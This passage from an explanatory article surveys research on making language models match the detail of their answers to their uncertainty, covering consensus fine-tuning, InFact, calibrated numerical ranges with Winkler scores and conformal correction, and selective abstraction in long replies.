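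Because coarse answers are easier to guess, lucky guesses could produce the same pattern. "An American record label", for example, is likely to be right for many English-language albums. The experiment doesn't control for this. A possible control is to ask about invented albums with similar titles and see how often the model gives the same coarse answer. Until someone does this, the levelling off is good evidence that coarse answers about rare subjects are often right, but weaker evidence that the models had stored them. The finding also dates from 2024, and Google has since replaced both models.

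### Cutting every answer to the same level

Another method cuts every answer to one fixed level of detail, for instance by deleting the day and month from every date. It takes much less compute because it needs no samples and no estimate of confidence.

Ellinger and Groh tried this on questions about the births and deaths of 1,640 prominent people from a Wikipedia list of essential biographies. They set aside a tenth of the people for testing. Ministral 3 3B, a small model from Mistral, got 38% of the test dates right. Cutting its answers to the year raised this to 75%, so more than a third of its answers had the right year in a date that the grader had marked wrong.

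Cutting also removes correct detail. Ministral correctly gave 10 June 1922 as Judy Garland's date of birth, and a fixed rule would reduce this to 1922. Fixed levels work only for facts with a standard hierarchy, which the name of a spouse or an author doesn't have. Still, any more elaborate method should do better than this simple one. Ellinger and Groh chose the fixed level for each model after seeing which gave the best test score, which made it harder to beat.

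### Training a model on what its answers share

DRAG has to sample many answers to every question. Ellinger and Groh instead sampled during training, so that the finished model could choose the level of detail in a single answer. They worked with four open models ranging from 31 billion to 1.2 billion parameters: Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.5-9B, Ministral 3 3B and LFM2.5-1.2B.

Each model answered every training question 20 times. A program extracted the date or place from each answer and found the most specific value that at least 16 of the 20 answers supported. This value became the training target, whether or not it was true. If the answers were readable but no value had that much support, the target was "I don't know". The researchers then rewrote the model's own sentences to express the target, so that training would change the level of detail and mostly preserve the style.

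The requirement of 16 answers was a compromise. On the development questions, thresholds of 70%, 80%, 90% and 100% gave targets with average scores of 0.36, 0.37, 0.36 and 0.34 on the log-scale utility, which rewards correct detail and penalizes errors. Raising the threshold from 70% to 100% reduced the share of questions with a usable target from 89% to 46%. The 80% threshold scored best, but only slightly, and Ellinger and Groh did not train models at the other thresholds.

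Each model got a different set of targets because each had different knowledge. Gemma's included 1,318 full dates and only 53 centuries. LFM's included 89 full dates and 728 centuries, and about a fifth of its targets were "I don't know".

Other kinds of fact have no simple levels for a program to compare, so Ellinger and Groh used the recognition test instead. They took questions from six relations in GRANOLA-EQ and kept an answer only if it passed under three different wordings of the question. This left only 69 to 85 examples per model, most of them at the coarsest level, but adding them to LFM's training raised its accuracy by 5 percentage points on dates and 11 on places. Utility rose only slightly.

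To check whether the gains came from extra training on questions about famous people, Ellinger and Groh trained a copy of LFM on the same questions, using its own single answers, rewritten in the same style, as targets. Its accuracy on dates went from 14% to 13%. A copy trained on the shared values reached 58%.

### Fine-tuning compared with the alternatives

The table gives each method's average utility. For "Instruction", the researchers told the untrained model to give a broader answer if it was unsure of the details and to say it didn't know if it was unsure of everything. DRAG used 20 samples per question.

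| Model | Questions | Untrained | Instruction | DRAG | Best fixed level | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5-1.2B | Dates | −0.74 | −0.74 | −0.36 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| LFM2.5-1.2B | Places | −0.34 | −0.33 | −0.35 | −0.08 | 0.10 |
| Ministral 3 3B | Dates | −0.24 | −0.20 | −0.33 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| Ministral 3 3B | Places | −0.12 | −0.25 | 0.17 | −0.04 | 0.05 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Dates | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.38 |
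| Qwen3.5-9B | Places | −0.19 | −0.17 | 0.18 | −0.08 | 0.12 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Dates | −0.03 | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Places | 0.19 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.17 |

For the three smaller models, fine-tuning scored higher than the best fixed level on both dates and places. Chance could explain three of these six differences, because the 95% confidence interval excludes zero only for Ministral's dates and for LFM's and Qwen's places. LFM's lead on dates is only 0.001.

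Ministral's score on places improved after training even though its accuracy fell from 44% to 32%. The published scores with and without the penalty for errors imply that it answered only about 6% of questions wrongly, so it must have given no answer to the remaining 62% or so. Its correct answers earned an average of 0.35, which is between the credit for a continent and the credit for a country. The trained model was therefore much less likely than the original to give a wrong answer, but it provided very little information.

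Fine-tuning helped Gemma less. It raised the score on dates from −0.03 to 0.16, but cutting every date to the year gave 0.30. After training, Gemma still got about 36% of dates wrong, whereas 83% of its original answers were right when cut to the year. This is probably because larger models repeat the same answer more often across samples. If Gemma gives the same wrong day in 16 of 20 samples, the training target is that day, and nothing in the procedure encourages a less precise answer. Fine-tuning did work where the samples differed. Gemma originally said the director David Lean died on 20 April 1991. After training it answered "April 1991", which is right, since he died on the 16th.

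DRAG improved on the untrained model in six of the eight rows, though by very little for Gemma on places. It had the highest score on places for Ministral and Qwen. But every question requires 20 samples and a further step to combine them. LFM sometimes failed at that step, repeating parts of its instructions instead of merging the answers.

The instruction alone did little for the three smaller models and made Ministral's place answers worse, but it gave the best result of any method for Gemma's place answers. Yona and colleagues had also found that telling PaLM 2 to match its level of detail to its uncertainty produced many more coarse answers. Larger models may be better at following such an instruction, although this evidence comes from only a handful of models. An instruction is easy to add, so it is worth trying first on a capable model. Neither team tested it on the strongest commercial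 models of late 2026.

The results for places are also less certain than those for dates. The program had to identify each place and work out which country or region contained it. A person checked 25 of its results and found 21 fully correct.

### Authors, spouses and record labels

Dates and places are convenient because people agree on their levels of detail. Ellinger and Groh tested whether the trained models would also adjust their detail on other topics, using 2,654 GRANOLA-EQ questions about authors, spouses, owners and record labels, none of which appeared in training. Some answers improved. LFM originally named Jean Racine as the author of the epic poem *Henriade*. After training, it answered that a French author wrote it, which is true because the poem is by Voltaire.

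The next table shows how each model's answers changed. A correct answer is "informative" if it says more than the question implies, so "a French author" counts but "an author" doesn't. Another language model, GPT-6 Luna, graded the answers. Its judgements of correctness matched a human's on 93% of a sample of answers.

| Model | Right | Right and informative | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
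| LFM2.5-1.2B | 7% → 38% | 7% → 33% | 93% → 48% | 0% → 13% |
| Ministral 3 3B | 12% → 36% | 12% → 34% | 88% → 58% | 0% → 5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 20% → 53% | 20% → 33% | 79% → 44% | 1% → 3% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 25% → 36% | 25% → 32% | 24% → 61% | 51% → 3% |

Accuracy rose for all four models, but some of the increase came from correct answers that were uninformative. Qwen's accuracy rose by 33 points, while its share of informative correct answers rose by 13. Most of the difference came from answers like "an author".

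Gemma got worse by most standards. It declined to answer about half of these questions before training and almost none afterwards. Ellinger and Groh compared the two versions question by question, preferring a correct answer to an abstention and an abstention to a wrong answer. If both answers were correct, they preferred the more detailed one. The untrained Gemma won 1,103 times and the trained one about 330. In 916 of those 1,103 comparisons, training had replaced an abstention with a wrong answer. For the other three models, the trained version won far more often than it lost.

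Gemma's training data probably explain this. Only about 2% of the targets were "I don't know", because Gemma nearly always had a consistent answer about the famous people in the training set. It seems to have learned to answer almost everything, including questions about obscure books and record labels. Ellinger and Groh suggest that the 80% threshold may have contributed, since it rewards answering even when some samples disagree. A training set with more obscure subjects might preserve the habit of abstaining, but they did not test this.

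Ellinger and Groh also compared the models with a fixed sentence for each relation, such as "*Henriade* was written by an author". These generic sentences won more often than they lost against every model, before and after training. This result follows largely from the rule that any true statement beats a wrong one. The generic sentence also wins whenever the model abstains. Few readers would find it useful, and people who expect an answer to be at least minimally informative would say "I don't know" instead.

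A fairer comparison is with a model that always abstains, which scores zero if a wrong answer loses as many points as a right one gains. A model beats that score only if it gives more right answers than wrong ones, and after training only Qwen does. LFM and Ministral improved a great deal but still gave more wrong answers than right ones, and Gemma's score fell from just above zero to well below it. On this kind of question, the trained models would have scored higher if they had abstained much more often.

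The trained models nevertheless tended to give less detail when their confidence was lower. Ellinger and Groh took the average word probability of each original answer as its confidence and compared the lowest quarter of answers with the highest. In every combination of model and question set, including two sets from other researchers, the trained model was more likely to have made the low-confidence answers coarser, with odds 1.3 to 11 times as high as for the high-confidence answers. The link was weakest on TruthfulQA, where it was no longer clear for some models after Ellinger and Groh controlled for the length and detail of the original answers.

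### When all the samples agree on an error

Every method that relies on agreement has trouble with errors that a model makes consistently. The chemist Harold Urey was born on 29 April 1893, but Gemma gave his birth year as 1898 in all 20 samples. It originally answered 29 January 1898, and after Ellinger and Groh trained it, it answered "1898". The new answer is just as wrong and may mislead more, since a reader could take the missing day and month as a sign that the model had left out whatever it was unsure of.

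"The 1890s" would have been right, but nothing in the samples indicated that the model should give such a broad answer. The same happened with Jomo Kenyatta, Kenya's first president, who died in Mombasa. All 20 samples gave Nairobi as the place of death, and so did the trained model, although "Kenya" would have been correct.

A less detailed answer can correct a consistent error by luck, if the samples agree at a level broad enough to include the right answer. Qwen originally gave Xi Jinping's birthplace as Fuping in Shaanxi, but the reference answer is Beijing. Its sampled answers had only China in common, so the trained model answered "the People's Republic of China", which is correct.

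If 16 samples support a false value, training uses it as a target like any other. Ellinger and Groh did not check the targets against Wikidata to remove such cases, and they say the method may improve accuracy but is not guaranteed to.

### InFact: training towards more detail

Training on reference answers avoids that problem, since an answer that contradicts the reference never becomes a target. Cohen, Biswas and de Melo (2025) took this approach in *InFact*, but with the opposite aim. They wanted models to give a detailed answer when they know one, such as "Honolulu" rather than "the United States" for Barack Obama's birthplace.

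The training has two stages and uses 3,000 questions whose answers are ranked by detail. A third of the questions come from GRANOLA-EQ. The rest have several right answers each, and a longer list counts as more detailed. In the first stage, the model answers each question once. If the answer is right but not at the most detailed level, the training target is an answer one level more detailed. If the answer is right and already at the most detailed level, the question is skipped. If the answer is wrong, the target is "I don't know".

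Cohen and colleagues' method can teach a model to abstain when its answer is partly correct. If a model answers "22 March 1958" for Mark Bils, the answer matches nothing on the list, so the model learns to abstain even though the year is right. Ellinger and Groh's method would make "1958" the target if enough samples agreed on it. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and explain that they designed their method for users who want only fully correct answers. If the model answers "1958" instead, the first stage of their method teaches it a month that it may not know. Ellinger and Groh avoided such targets because earlier research suggests that training a model on unfamiliar facts can make it hallucinate more.

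The second stage uses a reward that handles partial knowledge better. A correct answer at level j of the list earns 1/√j, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer earns −1. If the levels are day, month and year, a correct year earns 0.58. For a model with a 30% chance of getting the day right and a 95% chance of getting the year right, the expected reward is −0.40 for giving the day and 0.50 for giving the year. Giving the year is therefore better than giving the day or abstaining, even though the training is meant to produce more detailed answers.

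The combined training improved both accuracy and detail. On GRANOLA-EQ, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy rose from 61% to 75% and its informativeness score from 53 to 64. Training only on the most detailed answers gave an accuracy of 72% and an informativeness score of 58. Leaving out either stage of InFact reduced accuracy to about 65%.

On ordinary trivia questions, training mainly made Llama abstain more often. The original model answered every question in TriviaQA and got 53.5% right. After training, it answered about two thirds of them and got 70% of those right. Per 100 questions, it gave about 6 fewer right answers and 26 fewer wrong ones.

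These figures can't show whether InFact or consensus training is better, because the two teams used different models and tests. InFact's models had also trained on other questions from GRANOLA-EQ, whereas Ellinger and Groh tested theirs on kinds of fact absent from training. Pushing for detail also lengthened some answers. Cohen and colleagues examined 200 mistakes by their trained models and found that the original model had also been wrong in 84% of cases. In another 13%, the trained model's answer was much longer than the original's, and they suspect the model had learned to treat length as a sign of information.

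## Giving a number as a range

Some models answer a numerical question with a range even when nobody asks for one. *QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) gives the example of GPT-5.1, which forecast that Montreal's population in 2027 would be 4.76 million, with a "plausible range" of 4.52 to 4.96 million. The reply gave no probability for the range, whereas tests of ranges specify one, such as 90%.

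### Coverage, width and the Winkler score

Interval coverage is the share of a model's ranges that contain the true value. If its 90% ranges are calibrated, coverage is about 90%. Lower coverage means the ranges are too narrow or in the wrong place, and higher coverage means they are too wide. In calibration tests of single answers, the model supplies the confidence level, but here the tester sets it and the model adjusts the width of its range to match.

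A model can reach the right coverage with useless ranges. It could answer nine questions about birth years with "between 0 and 3000" and the tenth with "between 3 and 4", for a coverage of 90%. Testers therefore also look at width, which is the upper limit minus the lower one. The Winkler score, named after the statistician Robert Winkler, combines the two:

Score = (U − L) + (2/α) × (distance from the true value to the range)

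L and U are the lower and upper limits, and α is the probability left outside the range, which is 0.1 for a 90% range. The distance is zero if the range contains the true value. Testers average the score over all questions, and lower scores are better.

Suppose a theatre opened in 1925 and a model gives a 90% range of 1900 to 1920. The range is 20 years wide and misses by 5 years, each of which adds a penalty of 20, so the score is 20 + 20 × 5 = 120. A range of 1890 to 1930 contains the true year, so its score is its width, 40. If the theatre had opened in 1915, both ranges would have contained the year, and the narrower one would have had the lower, and therefore better, score of 20 rather than 40.

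A model can't improve its expected score by misstating its uncertainty. Moving the upper limit of a 90% range one year later always adds 1 point for the extra width, and it removes 20 points if the true year is after the original limit. The move therefore improves the expected score only if the chance of that is more than 1 in 20. The same holds at the lower end, so the best 90% range leaves a 5% chance on each side. For a 99% range the multiplier is 200 instead of 20, and scores at different confidence levels can't be compared directly.

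The score is also in the units of the answer, so in a test that mixes populations and ages, errors of a few million people would outweigh errors of a few years. Qin and Andriushchenko avoid this by taking logarithms of the limits and the true value before scoring. A range of 100 to 200 then has the same width as one of 1 million to 2 million, because the upper limit is twice the lower one in both.

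### Ranges for remembered facts

*Enriching students' conceptual understanding of confidence intervals* (2017) describes a classroom exercise in which students write a 90% range for each of ten trivia questions with numerical answers, then count how many of their ranges contain the answer. A student who knows nothing about a topic can still do well by giving a wide range. Ten questions give only a rough result, because a perfectly calibrated student would get all ten right about 35% of the time and eight or fewer about 26% of the time.

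The same exercise would work for a language model, ideally with several hundred questions about facts such as birth years. In the model tests described below, the model mostly has to estimate, predict or calculate numbers, so the results may not carry over to remembered facts.

A developer can build a range from repeated answers by cutting off the most extreme ones at each end, but this can fail when the model remembers a single wrong value. In the invented example of ten sampled birth dates for Mark Bils, the range from 1957 to 1961 contains the true year, 1958. But for Harold Urey's birth year, all 20 of Gemma's samples gave the same wrong answer, so the method would produce a range with no width, five years away from the truth. A model that works out an estimate step by step is probably less likely to reach exactly the same wrong figure every time.

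### Estimates

*LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test called FermiEval. Its questions come from Science Olympiad, a school competition, and require rough estimates, such as how many pennies it would take to cover Pennsylvania. Answers are given as exponents of ten, so the answer of 10¹³ pennies is written as 13, and a range of 12 to 14 spans a factor of 100. The researchers used 500 questions to develop corrections and another 500 to test them.

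In tests of small commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, ranges that should have held the answer 99% of the time did so only about 65% of the time on average. Requesting a different probability made little difference. GPT-4o-mini's ranges held the answer 63% of the time when 90% was requested, 59% when 95% was requested and 64% when 99% was requested.

Coverage was lower still when Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, asked eleven models about population statistics. They used 100 questions from each of four data sets, on personality traits, US health, health by country, and jobs. One question asks what percentage of people from Germany are extremely high in conscientiousness. The researchers computed the answers from raw data so that models could not just repeat a published figure. Each model gave a best estimate and a 95% range, and the range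 contained the correct answer between 9% and 44% of the time, depending on the model and how much reasoning it did.

Some of these ranges were in the wrong place as well as too narrow. On percentages from the US health survey, the models' median estimate was 18.0%, while the true median was 40.3%. A range centred on 18% has to be very wide to include 40%. The questions may also have contributed to the low coverage. The "true" figure for Germany comes from people who completed a particular personality test, so a model that estimates the figure for Germans in general is estimating something slightly different.

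*OpenEstimate* (Renda, Ross and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 178 statistics about jobs, company finance and health. Most describe a narrow group, such as the mean weight of US adults who have diabetes, take medication for depression and have cholesterol above a certain level. The other 19 describe a whole data set, such as the mean weight of all US adults, and these come closest to remembered facts. Each model chose a type of probability curve and set its centre and spread, rather than giving a range.

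The results were less one-sided than in the other studies. Models were overconfident about health and company finance but underconfident about jobs. For company finance, even the best models needed three standard deviations on either side of their estimates to cover 80% of the true values, compared with 1.3 for a calibrated normal curve.

Underconfidence could come from confusing uncertainty about an average with variation between individuals. Adults' weights differ by tens of kilograms, but a well-informed person can estimate the average to within a few. Renda and colleagues told models to express only uncertainty about the average, and a model that did not follow this instruction would give a curve that was much too wide.

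The estimates were still useful. Those from o4-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model, were closer to the truth than estimates from five randomly chosen records in 37% of cases for jobs, 51% for company finance and 74% for health. Combining the model's curve with those five records gave a better estimate than the records alone about 70% of the time in all three fields.

### Forecasts

Qin and Andriushchenko tested models' forecasts on 1,000 questions generated from news articles, such as how large the silver supply deficit would be in 2025. The answers became known between September 2025 and January 2026, after the models' training data ended. In the main test, models could search about 320,000 news articles before giving a 90% range.

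None of the 11 models reached 90% coverage. Gemini 3.1 Pro came closest at 79.1%, followed by Grok 4 at 76.4% and GPT-5.4 at 75.3%. DeepSeek v3.2 had the lowest coverage, at 61.5%.

The ranking changes when the score also accounts for the width of the ranges. GPT-5.1 covered slightly fewer true values than GPT-5.4 (74.6% against 75.3%) but had a clearly better score on the logarithmic version of the Winkler score. Claude Sonnet 4.5 covered 68.0%, and its score was relatively poor because many of its ranges were wide and still missed the true value.

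### Data analysis

A model with data and programming tools can calculate a range by standard statistical methods. Leban, Saarinen and Sun (2026), in *CausalDS*, tested whether this solves the problem. They gave twelve models a written story and a table of artificial data, and asked for quantities such as the size of one variable's effect on another. They knew the true values because they had generated the data.

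The models gave 2,231 usable 95% ranges, and only 39% of them contained the true value. The share was 79% when the table measured every variable directly and 29% when the measurements were noisiest. In 72% of the misses, the estimate was close to the truth but the range was too narrow. The typical range in this group would have had to be 2.7 times as wide to contain the true value.

In one task, the true effect was −0.121, but Claude Fable 5.1 calculated a range of −0.048 to 0.013 around an estimate of about −0.017. Noise in the measurements had made the effect look weaker than it was. Nearly all the models used standard methods, which allow for a limited number of rows but do not automatically allow for this distortion. All eight of the leading models missed the true value in all three attempts.

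### Why coverage differs so much

The studies used different target probabilities, which makes their results hard to compare. Coverage of 65% is a worse failure for 99% ranges than for 90% ranges. To put the results on one scale, the last column of the table gives an estimate of how many times wider the ranges would have to be to reach their target coverage, assuming that the errors follow a normal curve and every range is too narrow by the same factor.

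| Study | Task | Requested | Coverage | Widening needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qin and Andriushchenko | Forecasts, with news search | 90% | 61.5% to 79.1% | 1.3 to 1.9 times |
| Epstein and colleagues | Rough estimates | 99% | about 65% | 2.8 times |
| Leban and colleagues | Data analysis, with tools | 95% | 39% | 3.8 times |
| Hobor and colleagues | Population statistics | 95% | 9% to 44% | 3.4 to 17 times |

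These factors are only approximate, because real errors include more extreme cases than a normal curve does and some ranges are in the wrong place. But they show that the forecasts were much closer to calibrated than the estimates of population statistics, and that two models given the same questions can differ more than two studies do.

The forecasters had the advantage of relevant articles, and some questions were nearly settled by the time the articles ended. One asked how many deaths officials would have confirmed by October 2025 in the June crash of Air India Flight 171, and the articles ran to August. Coverage was about 86% when a model needed one round of searching and 65% when it needed five, probably because models searched more on harder questions.

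Coverage was also lower for large numbers. Most models in Qin and Andriushchenko's test had coverage above 80% when the true value was between 1 and 10, but below 65% when it was over 100,000. With large quantities, a model has to get the order of magnitude right before a wider range can help.

The widths still gave some indication of which answers were less certain, although the models didn't widen the ranges enough. In the forecasting test, every model tended to give wider ranges when its estimates were further off. Similarly, Leban and colleagues found that among tasks with equally noisy data, ranges that contained the true value were typically wider than those that missed it.

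### The perception-tunnel hypothesis

To explain why coverage stayed near 65% whatever probability they asked for, Epstein and colleagues propose that a model has a full probability distribution for the answer but acts as if it had access to only a slice of it. The slice contains a fixed share β of the total probability, and its position changes at random each time someone asks. The model then gives the range that would be right if the slice were the whole distribution.

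A 90% range therefore takes in 90% of the slice. If the full distribution is accurate, the expected coverage is

Coverage = (1 − α) × β

As the requested probability approaches 100%, coverage approaches β but cannot exceed it. With β = 0.65, the formula gives coverage of 59% for 90% ranges, 62% for 95% and 64% for 99%. GPT-4o-mini's figures were 63%, 59% and 64%. This is a reasonable match, but the test is easy because the formula has one adjustable number and there are only three results to fit.

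The hypothesis also predicts that the limits will vary when someone asks the same question many times, because the slice moves. A developer can use the spread of these limits to recover the full distribution. For a 90% range, the method takes the 5th percentile of all the lower limits and the 95th percentile of all the upper limits.

An example with β = 0.65 shows why this would work. The slice can start anywhere from the bottom of the full distribution to its 35th percentile. The lower limit of a 90% range cuts off 5% of the slice, or 3.25% of the full distribution, so the lower limits fall between the 3.25th and 38.25th percentiles. One twentieth of the way between them is 3.25 + 0.05 × 35 = 5, the correct percentile. The result is the same for any β, so the developer doesn't need to know its value.

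Qin and Andriushchenko's results partly fit the hypothesis. They asked three models for 80%, 90% and 95% ranges and found that coverage fell further below the requested probability as that probability rose. The formula gives the same pattern, with a shortfall of (1 − α)(1 − β).

However, a model that gave roughly the same range whatever probability was requested would also have nearly constant coverage. Repeating each question would help distinguish the two explanations, because the ranges should shift from one attempt to the next if the perception tunnel is the cause.

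The hypothesis also does not explain consistent bias well. A randomly placed slice should be too low about as often as too high, but the models that Hobor and colleagues tested mostly gave health figures that were too low. With such a bias, combining many ranges would recover a distribution centred on the wrong value.

People often prefer an informative range to a safer, wider one, as Ackerman and Goldsmith's students did. Models may pick up this preference from the human text they learn from, which would be another reason their ranges are narrow, but this is only a conjecture.

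### Model size, reasoning effort and web search

Larger models generally do better. In Hobor and colleagues' test, Claude Opus 4.5's best estimates had a median error of about 23%, and its coverage was 42.6%. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 had a median error of about 90% and coverage of 9.5%. In the forecasting test, newer models usually had higher coverage than older ones from the same company.

Yet general ability doesn't guarantee good ranges. Of the twelve models in Leban and colleagues' test, GPT-6 Astra was the best at recognising when a question could not be answered from the data. Ranges were its weakest kind of answer, and their quality varied a lot when it repeated the same tasks ten times.

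The evidence on reasoning effort is mixed, even for a single model. Qin and Andriushchenko gave models background information with each question and varied how much the models reasoned. Claude Opus 4.5's coverage rose from 65.4% at low effort to 72.6% at high effort. GPT-5.1's coverage peaked at 78.4% at medium effort and fell to 76.0% at high effort. But when Hobor and colleagues asked Opus 4.5 for population statistics, its median error was about 23% at every setting. Across all their reasoning models, more effort widened the ranges but did not significantly change coverage. Renda and colleagues also found that neither effort nor the wording of the request made much difference.

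A likely explanation is that reasoning helps a model use information it already has, such as the background given with a forecasting question. If the model has never learned how common a health condition is, thinking for longer will not supply the figure.

Comparing effort levels can also mislead when a model skips questions. DeepSeek-Reasoner's median error was 5.9% at low effort and 24.2% at high effort, but this doesn't show that more reasoning made it less accurate. At low effort, it reached its output limit before giving an answer on 89% of the questions, and those it did answer tended to be easier.

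Web search helped in one study and mostly hurt in the other. Searching news articles improved forecasts, especially from weaker models. In Hobor and colleagues' smaller experiment with population statistics, models with web search gave the better estimate in only 40% of comparisons. Search raised the median error of Gemini 3 Pro by 77% and that of Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 140%. GPT-5.2's median error fell by about half, but on only 32 questions, so chance could explain the change.

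These findings are less contradictory than they look. Hobor and colleagues chose statistics that do not appear in published sources, so a search may have returned figures for a different group or year. They also compared the accuracy of the estimates, and a range's coverage can improve or worsen while the estimate at its centre stays the same.

A simpler step is to state the probability in the request. When Qin and Andriushchenko asked for a range without specifying 90%, GPT-5.4's coverage dropped from 75.3% to 68.2% and Claude Opus 4.6's from 73.6% to 67.0%. Someone who asks a chatbot for "a rough range" will probably get an even narrower range than if they had asked the same model for a 90% range.

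### Widening ranges with split conformal prediction

If a model's ranges are too narrow in a predictable way, a developer can measure the shortfall and correct it. Split conformal prediction does this with a set of calibration questions whose answers the developer knows. The model itself doesn't change. The version that Epstein and colleagues use has four steps:

1. Ask the model for a range on each of n calibration questions.
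2. Score each range by how far the true value y lies outside it, using s = max(L − y, y − U). The score is negative if the true value is inside the range.
3. Sort the scores from smallest to largest and take the one in position k = (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up. Call this score q.
4. For every new question, lower the bottom of the model's range by q and raise the top by q.

Suppose a developer has 19 calibration questions about opening years and wants 90% ranges. The model's ranges contain the true year 12 times and miss it 7 times, by 1, 2, 3, 5, 6, 8 and 14 years. Here k is 0.9 × 20 = 18, so q is the second-largest score, 8. The theatre's range of 1900 to 1920 becomes 1892 to 1928, which contains 1925, and its Winkler score improves from 120 to 36. If the model's ranges had been too wide, q would have been negative and the correction would have narrowed them.

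The method works because the new question's score is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 20 scores. It therefore has an 18/20, or 90%, chance of being one of the 18 smallest, and in each of those cases the widened range contains the true value. This argument requires the calibration questions and new questions to be exchangeable, meaning that any order of them would have been equally likely, but it assumes nothing about the shape of the errors or how the model produced its ranges. *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior* (2025) describes exchangeability as slightly weaker than the usual assumption that all the questions are independent draws from the same source.

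On FermiEval, the correction brought coverage very close to the requested level for every model. It also improved the average Winkler score by 25% for 90% ranges and 59% for 99% ranges, so the benefit of fewer misses outweighed the penalty for wider ranges.

Adding a fixed amount to every range makes sense when all the answers are on the same scale, as with powers of ten. It would not work for a mixture of percentages and salaries, since an extra 10 is a lot for one and nothing for the other. Hobor and colleagues therefore divide each error by the width of the model's range:

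s = |y − estimate| / (U − L)

The corrected range extends q times the original width on either side of the estimate. For example, if the model estimates 35% with a range of 30% to 40% and q is 2, the new range is 15% to 55%. Wide ranges grow more than narrow ones, so this version uses the model's information about which answers are less certain. But it can't widen a range that has no width, such as one built from 20 identical birth years.

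After this correction, coverage was close to 95% in most of their tests, but the ranges became much wider, and a small calibration set made their width unreliable. Each data set supplied at most 30 calibration questions per model and effort setting. With n = 30 and a target of 95%, k is also 30, so the worst error determines the width of every corrected range. For 99% ranges, a developer needs at least 99 calibration questions to get a finite correction.

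### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee applies to the average over similar questions, not to each question. A model's ranges could contain the right answer for all of 80 easy questions but only half of 20 hard ones, which gives an average coverage of 90%. For someone who asks only hard questions, half the ranges would miss.

Leban and colleagues found that the ranges contained the true value 79% of the time with clean data and 29% of the time with the noisiest data. A single correction for both groups of questions would tend to make the ranges too wide for the first and leave them too narrow for the second. A developer can calibrate each group separately, but needs enough questions with known answers in each group and a way to tell which group a new question belongs to.

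The guarantee also fails if the new questions are different in kind from those used for calibration. Reference dates are easier to find for famous people, so a developer might calibrate on them and then apply the correction to obscure people. Since models usually know less about obscure people, the corrected ranges would probably still be too narrow.

Even with similar questions, the 90% is an average over the calibration sets a developer might have drawn. The long-run coverage of any one correction typically differs from 90% by about 6 or 7 percentage points with 19 calibration questions, and by little more than 1 point with 500.

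A range can have the correct probability of containing the true value and still be too wide to be useful. If a model knows almost nothing, conformal correction may turn its answer into "between 5% and 90%". Conformal methods can also control errors in longer texts by setting a threshold for rewriting uncertain claims.

### Ranges from word probabilities and internal states

A developer can also build a range from the probabilities a model assigns to possible answers, without asking it to state one. Epstein and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini for only the power of ten, as a whole number, and read the probabilities of the 20 most likely first tokens. They added up the probabilities, starting with the most likely number, until the total passed the target probability. They then used the smallest and largest numbers included as the limits of the range.

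Suppose the model assigns 0.50 to the number 5, 0.30 to 6, 0.15 to 4 and 0.05 to 9. The first three probabilities add up to 0.95, so the 90% range is 4 to 6. A 99% range must also include 9, so it runs from 4 to 9. The next table compares GPT-4o-mini's stated ranges with ranges computed from word probabilities and with its stated ranges after conformal correction.

| Requested | Coverage, stated | Coverage, word probabilities | Winkler score, stated | Winkler score, word probabilities | Winkler score, conformal |
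|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 63% | 85% | 27.9 | 33.3 | 20.8 |
| 95% | 59% | 89% | 55.6 | 52.7 | 42.7 |
| 99% | 64% | 90% | 237.6 | 191.0 | 109.0 |

Word probabilities gave much better coverage than the stated ranges, so GPT-4o-mini's probabilities contained information about its uncertainty that its stated ranges did not reflect. However, the Winkler score was worse at the 90% level, so the extra coverage did not make up for the width of the ranges or the size of the remaining misses. Conformal correction had the best score at every level.

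This method needs no calibration questions, but it has no guarantee and requires access to probabilities. Of the three models' services, only OpenAI's supplied enough of them. The method is also convenient only when the whole answer fits in the first token. A year or a population usually takes several tokens, so the developer would have to combine probabilities over many possible continuations or sample repeatedly.

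Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression*, estimate the distribution of a model's answers from its internal activity instead of sampling repeatedly. They gave Llama-2-7B, an older open model from Meta, a series of numbers to continue and trained a probe to predict this distribution from the activity just before the model writes its first digit. The probe estimates the order of magnitude first and then the value at that scale, which lets it handle both small and large numbers.

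The probe's 95% ranges contained 95% to 96% of the model's sampled answers on artificial series similar to those used in training. On real series from collections not used in training, its 90% ranges contained 82% of the sampled answers, or 68% when the probe was trained only on artificial data.

These figures are not comparable with the others in this section, because they measure how well the probe predicts the model's answers, and those answers may all be wrong. The probe is faster than sampling, since its single prediction of the next number was about as accurate as the average of 20 to 25 samples.

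Conformal correction can start from any of these ranges, whether the model outputs them or a developer builds them from samples, word probabilities or a probe. The guarantee is the same in each case, but ranges that already reflect how uncertain each answer is need less widening, so they are more informative.

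## Making uncertain claims in longer texts less specific

In *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026) found that the average model-written biography contains about 50 separate claims. A model may know some of the facts in a biography exactly, some roughly and some not at all. If it refuses to write the biography because it is unsure of one date, it also withholds everything else it knows about the person.

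In *Answer Only as Precisely as Justified* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.4 wrote long replies to 2,280 questions. The replies contained 11,705 claims, of which about 900 lacked support in the available evidence. Withholding the least reliable replies in full removed about 770 of the unsupported claims, but also nearly 3,600 supported ones. Deleting single claims instead removed about as many unsupported ones and only about 110 supported ones.

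Removing a detail can make a false claim true. In a February 2023 demonstration, Google's Bard chatbot credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the "very first pictures" of a planet outside the solar system. The first such pictures were nearly two decades older. Google's parent company lost about $100 billion in market value after the mistake drew attention. Goren and colleagues point out that Bard would have been right if it had said only that the telescope had taken pictures of such planets. Deleting the claim would also have avoided the error, but would have told the reader less.

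### Selective Abstraction step by step

Selective Abstraction, the method that Goren and colleagues propose, edits a text after a model has written it. The same model does the writing, scoring and rewriting:

1. The model writes a full reply.
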